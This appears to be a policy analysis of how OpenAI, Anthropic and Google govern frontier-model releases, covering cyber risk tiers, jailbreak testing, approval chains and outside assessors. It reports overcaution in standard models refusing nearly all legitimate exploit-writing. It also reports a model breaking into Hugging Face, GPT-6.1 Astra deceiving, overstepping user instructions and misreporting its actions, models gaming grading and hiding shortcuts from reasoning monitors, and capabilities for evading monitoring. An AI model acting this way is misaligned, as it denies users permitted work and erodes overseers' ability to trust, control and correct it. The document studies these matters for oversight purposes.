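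Account enforcement makes repeated attempts to build exploits riskier, because OpenAI may move the attacker's account to the stricter setting or ban it. Attackers can respond by spreading the work over several accounts, a tactic OpenAI includes in its threat model.

Tests of the whole system are more informative than the 91.5% figure. OpenAI replayed known cyber jailbreaks against Astra with its safeguards on and got no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. Systematic variations on known attacks also failed, but a search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added measures against them. Four private firms also looked for serious jailbreaks, taking into account how much blocked behaviour each one opened up and how much it weakened the model, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

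The firms could see which layer had blocked a request, which ordinary attackers can't, so the firms' failure is fairly good evidence, though it covers only one testing period. OpenAI thinks any model of this kind is likely to have some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make finding one slow and expensive.

### The cost to defenders

Security professionals have complained that frontier models refuse too much of their legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. OpenAI's tests support this complaint. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With Daybreak Blue settings, it completed 92%. On simulated attacks for security testing, its completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

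The standard version therefore blocks nearly all of this work, even when the user has permission to do it. OpenAI warned that its checks might also interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially when an agent runs for a long time. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin defended the limits on Astra, telling reporters that its abilities would help defenders but "could also make attackers more effective" without the right safeguards, according to Axios. OpenAI is moving defenders into Daybreak instead of loosening the rules for everyone. This has worked for at least some customers. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to finish over weeks of on-and-off attempts. His comment is not a neutral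 review, since OpenAI chose to publish it, but it is consistent with the large difference in completion rates.

The solution is still incomplete for Astra. OpenAI measured the 92% completion rate with settings that Daybreak Blue customers still could not use on Astra more than two months after launch. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. An independent researcher looking for flaws in open-source software will therefore usually have to use a weaker model or go without help writing exploits. Some of the people left out are among those OpenAI says it wants to help before attackers catch up.

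Whether the restrictions are worth this drawback depends on what other models attackers can use. Blocking the public from Astra's most dangerous skills gives defenders time to find and fix flaws if Astra is well ahead of every model without such restrictions. If a comparable model's weights are publicly available, the restrictions mostly slow down honest users. OpenAI predicted in February that such models were coming soon, so it has good reason to speed up the vetting of defenders.

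### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic divided users in a similar way, though its Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber tier. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. These organisations used the model to secure their software through Project Glasswing. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* describes the model as a direct competitor to Daybreak.

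The evidence for a jump in capability was mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. That seems enough to justify a cautious release. But the policy had no cyber threshold, so it gave outsiders no rule for judging why this model needed restrictions when earlier ones had not, or when Anthropic could lift them.

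Anthropic made a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, generally available about two months later. When its filter flags a request, a weaker model answers instead. An attacker who is flagged gets no more help than the weaker model would give, and a defender flagged by mistake still gets an answer. A mistaken flag therefore disrupts users less than it would if the model simply refused, which makes it easier for Anthropic to use broad filters. But this arrangement is only as safe as the weaker model, which needs adequate safeguards of its own.

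The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) noted that Anthropic kept the division when it launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Governments had requested some of the limits on GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Google's cyber tier calls for a safety case review instead of a fixed set of user restrictions, so Google could rely on filters, vetted access or some other combination. Google is also less strict than OpenAI about weight protection, as it does not recommend stronger protection for a model at its cyber tier, while OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints.

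Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but did try to game its grading in rare cases during training. These results concern unauthorised behaviour by the model, the risk that the Hugging Face incident made obvious. They do not address which users should have access to its cyber skills.

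Google also tries not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, because a penalty could make the reasoning look cleaner while causing a monitor to miss more problems. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the reasoning itself. The model then discussed its shortcuts openly 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

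## Who inside the company approves release, and how the rules can change

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each decide internally whether a model is safe enough to release. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Google does not say who decides. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic have some power to intervene, but usually only after the executives have decided.

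### The approval chains

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | Not stated |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
| What the board does | Oversees decisions and can reverse them | Learns of the decision, but must approve it if marginal risk plays a major role | Not stated |
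| Who changes the rules | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The board, on a proposal from the two executives | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates |

At OpenAI, staff write a Capabilities Report on the model's test results. If the model has reached a tier, they also write a Safeguards Report, which describes the protections and estimates the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions.

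OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. Leadership can reject its advice or decide without it, and OpenAI states in the Preparedness Framework that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also picks the chair and appoints members for one-year terms, so members who want another term have a reason not to object too often, even if nobody pressures them.

The board can overrule the chief executive, but the framework does not require the board's consent before a launch. The board's safety committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. The original framework (OpenAI, 2023) gave the board a more active role. Leadership had to consult it on appointments to the advisory group, and the board was supposed to get a monthly risk report and other documents without having to ask. OpenAI left these provisions out of the 2025 version.

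The Preparedness team was responsible for the monthly report and also designed and ran the tests. The 2025 framework doesn't mention the team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026, shortly before the company assessed Astra. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the newspaper was right, disbanding the team broke no rule in the current framework, which doesn't specify who does the testing.

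Anthropic's executives approve a Risk Report that covers all the company's public models and comes out every three to six months. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment can follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors. Because most releases fall between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves individual deployment decisions.

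Under Anthropic's policy, the same officer interprets the rules, proposes changes to them and handles reports of violations. Staff can take a complaint to an executive who does not report to the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. Anthropic also promises to share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version was misleading. Until July 2026, it had promised to share the report with all staff who had regular clearance. It narrowed the group because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

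Google allows an external release only after its governance function has found the remaining risk acceptable. The function also reviews the safety case if the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, and it can waive the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. Google describes "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures" but names no committee or officer, so outsiders who want to check that the right person approved a Gemini model don't know whose approval to look for. The process may still be just as rigorous as OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

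### When a rival's release counts

A developer's safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can get the same help from another company's model. All three companies therefore allow themselves to consider what rivals have released.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously" confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. OpenAI says the last two requirements are meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

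They would do so if two companies both followed them, since neither could drop below the other. They offer less protection if one developer has no such policy, because OpenAI could then lower its safeguards to just above that developer's.

A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decision without any announcement. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. OpenAI is required to tell the public only when it formally adjusts its requirements. If the group found weaker safeguards sufficient because a similar model was already available, outsiders might never learn why.

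Google's version has fewer conditions. Google reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. It can also protect a model's weights less than it recommends, if the protection matches what other developers give similar models. The framework does not require Google to announce that it relied on such a comparison or to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. Google argues that its security recommendations will work only if the whole industry follows them.

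Anthropic has the strictest procedure for using this argument. If the comparison with other developers plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors if it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies even "partly" on the comparison. A report that relies partly on the comparison, without giving it a major role, doesn't need the board's approval. The policy does not specify who decides whether the role is major, but the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about interpretation.

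Anthropic does not bind itself to its stricter recommendations for the industry, because it fears losing ground to less careful developers. It promises to delay a "highly capable" model in only two situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead, and does not yet have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All competitors with such a model have strong safety measures, and Anthropic does not yet match them.

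The promises don't cover the case where a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even then, but doesn't commit to one. Commercial pressure to continue would also be greatest in that case. Anthropic thinks some developers are likely enough to continue without strong protections that it wants to prepare for that.

The main objection to all these clauses is that small additions to risk accumulate, which is why Anthropic's 2023 baseline excluded rival models. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each raises the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 10% over the previous level. Each can truthfully say it added little, but together they multiply the risk by 1.1^10, or about 2.6.

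The companies' argument still holds when a rival's model really is as dangerous, but a developer that wants to launch has an incentive to overestimate the danger of that model. Anthropic requires approval from the board and the Trust, which is useful because it brings in people who did not prepare the case for release.

### How the consequence of a tier changed

The table compares OpenAI's original rules with the 2025 rules under which it released a Critical model.

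| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition for release | A score of "medium" or below after mitigation | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | A score of "high" or below after mitigation | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
| How OpenAI tests safeguards | It reruns the capability tests on the protected model | It assesses each safeguard separately |
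| Zero-day exploits needed for Critical | "Across all software projects" | In "many hardened real-world critical systems" |

It is unclear whether the 2023 rule would have kept Astra off the market. The old definition of Critical was much harder to meet, since no one could show that a model had broken all software. Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system look more like the old High tier, which covered exploits against hardened targets without human help. Astra could still have been Critical under the other condition, which covers new kinds of attack and is the same in both versions.

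Either way, the public version of Astra would have needed a score of medium after mitigation. It might have received one, because it refuses nearly all requests to write exploits, and refusing test questions lowers a model's score. OpenAI abandoned this method in 2025 as "flawed". However, the 2023 framework called for testing the "worst known case" with safeguards on, so the jailbreaks testers found might have raised the score.

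GPT-6 Cyber would have been harder to approve under the 2023 framework, because a model tuned for security work could hardly have scored medium by refusing requests. But the framework said in brackets that "restricting deployment to trusted parties" could be an effective mitigation. OpenAI could have used that exception, since it released GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers.

The 2023 rule may therefore have been less strict than it looks, but outsiders could have checked it more easily. OpenAI promised a scorecard showing each model's risk level before and after mitigation, and anyone could have compared the level after mitigation with the ceiling. Under the 2025 rule, an outsider has to judge whether a set of safeguards is good enough.

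OpenAI said the update contained stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because OpenAI lists many possible safeguards and ways to test them but calls the lists illustrative and doesn't say how small the remaining risk must be.

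Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) went further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They sorted the framework's provisions by whether they require, encourage or merely allow an action, and concluded that the framework lets the chief executive deploy models with very dangerous capabilities. The framework does say that High models "must have" sufficient safeguards before release. But leadership can accept "any residual risks" and makes the final decision, so the guarantee is only as strong as leadership's idea of what is sufficient. The analysis is convincing about what the framework allows, but it can't show how often OpenAI would use that freedom.

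Under its rule for Critical models, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards "that would meet a Critical standard", but its framework contains no such standard. The framework's appendix covers only High. In August and September 2026, OpenAI described special safeguards for Astra in blog posts and a system card, and it can reasonably argue that it has now specified them. Outsiders can read the descriptions but have no published standard to compare them with.

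### Who can rewrite the rules

OpenAI's leadership decides both whether to release a model and whether to change the Preparedness Framework, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. An executive could therefore change an inconvenient rule instead of breaking it, unless the board stepped in. Anthropic has a stronger check, since its board must approve changes after consulting the Trust, but the board still approved five versions in 2026.

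Revisions can remove a category of risk. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported this as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through other policies.

Anthropic has removed or loosened specific requirements over time, according to its changelog. In October 2024 the company removed a fixed safety margin from its testing rules and allowed six months between full assessments instead of three. It also replaced tests set in advance, which its board would have approved, with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at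 the current one. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, some of them persuasive. For example, it said the three-month rule had forced teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Still, most of these changes gave Anthropic more discretion and left outsiders with fewer fixed requirements to check.

Some revisions have made the rules stricter. OpenAI's 2025 update added safeguards against misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. These safeguards apply even when the company uses the models only internally. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust power to request an external review of a Risk Report.

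OpenAI announced the latest rewrite of its safety framework on 18 August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened, according to Fortune. The existing framework focuses on releases, so it was poorly suited to an accident during testing. OpenAI said the new version would combine safeguards for training and deployment, and that the company intended to involve outside organisations.

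The new version does not appear to have come out by early December. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it contains models during research, tests them before internal use and protects them after release.

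OpenAI has now released two Critical models, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, without first updating its framework. It had said it expected to make the update first, which is weaker than promising to, and its current practices seem stricter than the framework's 2025 text. But as long as these practices appear only in blog posts and system cards, OpenAI can relax them without amending the framework.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

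OpenAI delayed the release of one model in 2026 and cancelled the release of another. A spokesperson told Fortune that the release of the original Astra had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", first because of the pause after the Hugging Face break-in and then because OpenAI spent extra time on safety. The cancelled model was GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed this later that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

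Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so cancelling the launch was a commercial sacrifice.

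The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's management will sometimes stop a launch. It is weaker evidence that the cyber and CBRN tiers stop launches, because Jain's reasons were about alignment, and OpenAI had released the original Astra despite its Critical rating.

Alignment and cyber risk are connected. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can argue that a capable model is safe because it consistently follows instructions. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions undermines that argument, with worse consequences if it is also good at hacking.

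Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders can't work out where the bar is from a comparison with the previous model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). Without a fixed threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether the successor was much better or only just good enough.

### What staff have said

Employees can see evidence their companies withhold from the public, so their doubts are worth taking seriously. At OpenAI, they can request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, though the company may limit what it shares about sensitive matters.

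By early October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson knew the process well, and outsiders rely on the reports Robinson's team wrote. But a complaint about culture is hard to verify and doesn't by itself show that OpenAI broke its framework or placed a model in the wrong tier. OpenAI's decision a few days earlier to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra lends its reply some support.

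On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

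OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This was a change of tone from August, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI announced its training pause a few days after that August statement. Both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings, which made any delay more costly.

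If staff doubt that a model can be released safely and executives agree to hold it back, the approval process has worked as intended. But Axios also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and the companies' rules for internal use are weaker. Google's framework does not require it to reduce misuse risk to an acceptable level before using a model internally. Anthropic's policy requires a public risk analysis of an internal model between Risk Reports only if the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. It has no such requirement for an internal model that is much better only at hacking or designing biological weapons.

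## What outside testers see, and whether they can stop a release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let outsiders examine some of their models, but none of their published policies lets an outside tester block a release. Outsiders have found jailbreaks that a company then fixed, and some have criticised a company's reasoning in public. Cases where outsiders changed a model's tier or stopped its release are much harder to find.

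"External testing" in a launch announcement can mean that outsiders measured what the model can do, attacked its safeguards, reviewed the company's argument that the risk is acceptable, or audited whether the company followed its own procedure. A good result in one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a firm's failure to jailbreak a model after a month of trying doesn't establish that the model is in the right risk tier.

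### Who does the work, and on what terms

The best-known capability testers include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The nonprofit SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and the company Irregular specialises in cyberattacks. METR mostly measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own.

These testers usually work through the developer's interface shortly before release. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided both the final model and a version without the usual refusals, along with the raw chain of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire about its key claims. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for changes.

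Private firms do much of the work of attacking safeguards. The four that tried to jailbreak Astra have long relationships with OpenAI. Repeat work helps them learn OpenAI's policies and refine their attacks, but it also makes OpenAI a client they could lose. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and payment never depends on the result. The two government institutes are publicly funded, so they depend less on any one developer's goodwill, but they still need a developer's permission to test its unreleased models.

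Reviewing a company's reasoning requires confidential documents. OpenAI's leadership relied on an internal Safeguards Report when it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, and the public got a summary. OpenAI does take outside advice at an earlier stage, having shown its biological attack scenarios to selected third parties and held a two-day workshop on the Critical tier with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders. Such advice can improve the tests, but the advisers were not checking a particular release.

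Procedural audits are the rarest of the four. Anthropic promises to have a third party review, about once a year, whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that the right people signed every document on time even if those people had put the model in the wrong tier. Some US states will also require audits.

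| Job | Examples | Typical access | Who controls publication | Can a bad result block release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing capability | UK AISI, CAISI, SecureBio, Irregular, METR | The model before release, sometimes without refusals | Often the developer, through its system card or a right to approve posts | No |
| Attacking safeguards | Private firms, SecureBio, UK AISI | The protected model, sometimes with a view of what blocked a request | Often the developer | No, though it may prompt a fix |
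| Reviewing the reasoning | METR, for Anthropic | A private version of the company's report | The reviewer, except for confidential details | No |
| Auditing procedure | A third party that Anthropic hires | Not stated | Not stated | No |

### What outsiders found in GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio's results broadly confirmed OpenAI's own evidence on biology. Both ran the same kind of virology troubleshooting test, which SecureBio developed. Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's test, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct, which implies that it refused about 7.3% of the questions. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, OpenAI's result would be 55.8 / (100 − 7.3), or about 60%, while SecureBio got 57.8% on a pre-release version. Both figures are far above OpenAI's threshold of 31%.

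SecureBio also tested abilities that OpenAI's four tests for the High tier do not cover. Without its refusals, Astra could reproduce biological AI models from published papers at 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of evading the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders, it scored 0.728, against Sol's 0.726. But one of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen to get full marks for both the strategy and its execution. SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable in practice.

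The outside results for the biological safeguards were less favourable. In SecureBio's test, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own refusal tests gave safety scores of 99.8% for severe requests and 97.0% for dual-use ones. The two organisations used different questions and may disagree about what the model should refuse, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI's figures are wrong. SecureBio has also noted that the answers its test counts as failures can vary widely in risk. Still, a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would think the model refused almost everything it should.

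In Irregular's cyberattack tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let anyone read and change data in a widely used database system without logging in. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

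OpenAI's Critical rating was therefore more cautious than Irregular's results alone would suggest, but OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra get further against hardened software. Outside testers may well underestimate a model if they run it for less time or with fewer copies in parallel.

UK AISI examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. It estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48%. UK AISI concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring.

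However, UK AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall. It also lacked access to some of the reasoning summaries it had planned to use in its cyber evaluations, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyberattacks. These limits leave an important gap because OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring.

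### Results for other models

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of an outside finding that led to a repair. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that drew out prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version of the safeguards worked.

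UK AISI also runs the same tests on different companies' models, which allows comparisons that the developers' own tiers don't. On its expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated break-in to a company network, and GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real break-in would be harder.

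Despite the models' similar capability, only selected organisations got access to Mythos Preview, while ordinary users could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. The restrictions don't have to be identical, since one company may have better filters, but no outside body had the authority to determine whether that explained the difference.

For later Claude models, outside work has focused on other risks. METR, for example, examined Opus 5.5's effect on AI research. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named UK AISI, Apollo Research and the security firms Vaultis and Dreadnode among its outside testers. Readers also need to know what each one tested, for how long, and what Google did about the results.

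OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits CAISI and UK AISI with "concrete improvements" to its systems, including work on safeguards against biological misuse. In all of these examples, including GPT-5.5, outside findings helped a company strengthen its safeguards, but there is no public sign that any finding moved a model to another tier or led a company to cancel a launch. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. The Decoder reported that the limits on early access to GPT-5.6 followed a request from the US government.

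### Anthropic's external review clause

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for an outside review of its reasoning, but they apply in a narrow set of cases. It must get a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research.
- It is "significantly redacted", which means that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right.

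The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. A chemical or biological tier does not trigger the clause, so if a model passed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic could redact most of the evidence about it without having to show that evidence to an outsider. The Trust could still request a review, which might be public or private.

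When a review does take place, the rules on independence are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the work and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Family members, partners and housemates of Anthropic staff are also excluded. A reviewer's income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

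Reviewers see the whole report except anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, but Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. They assess the evidence and reasoning, state their disagreements, and judge whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They must keep confidential details secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

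The timing weakens all this. Anthropic sends the report to the board and the Trust after the two executives have approved it, and to the reviewers within a week of that. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so by default they are commenting on a decision the company has already made. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may require this later.

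### METR's review of the misalignment section

On 20 October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

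METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best evidence so far that private access can change an outsider's conclusion.

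METR did not review the part of the Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic's clause doesn't require anyone to review it unless a model has also passed the research threshold. That part would benefit from outside review too, because Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 and novel weapons was a close call. MCNAIR's review of Mythos 5.1 used public evidence, so it could not have found the kind of discrepancy METR found.

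### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Testing a finished model also misses what happens earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during development. Many risks depend on how a company uses and monitors its models internally, which testers cannot see through an API.

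In September 2026, Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, recommended that such assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on the organisations' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

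| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
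| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

None of the four is responsible for checking a cyber or biological tier. Their work still matters for Astra's release because OpenAI's safeguards for the model depend partly on alignment and monitoring.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which Transluce staff will work in OpenAI's offices on OpenAI devices. They can examine several models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, as well as the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents. OpenAI must approve each person and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

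Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about internal-only models, which are the ones outsiders know least about. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to that committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. This is the closest any outside assessor comes to having the power to stop a launch, but the assessor still has to persuade the committee, which is not obliged to act.

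Apollo works under similar limits. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this affected its conclusions.

OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Conflicts are a concern in this small field. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly rejected the idea.

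Researchers quickly said that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

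OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some restrictions are reasonable for a first attempt, especially when assessors handle unreleased models. But on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach an answer. If so, the programme could end with a report that mostly explains what the assessors could not check.

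### The case for leaving the judgement to the company

A developer's staff know the model best because they have watched it through training, can spend heavily on running it, and can read its full transcripts. The Astra evidence supports this. OpenAI's experts found an attack on a hardened browser, while Irregular saw none on hardened targets. OpenAI also noticed from transcripts that a label in a protein test gave away part of the answer.

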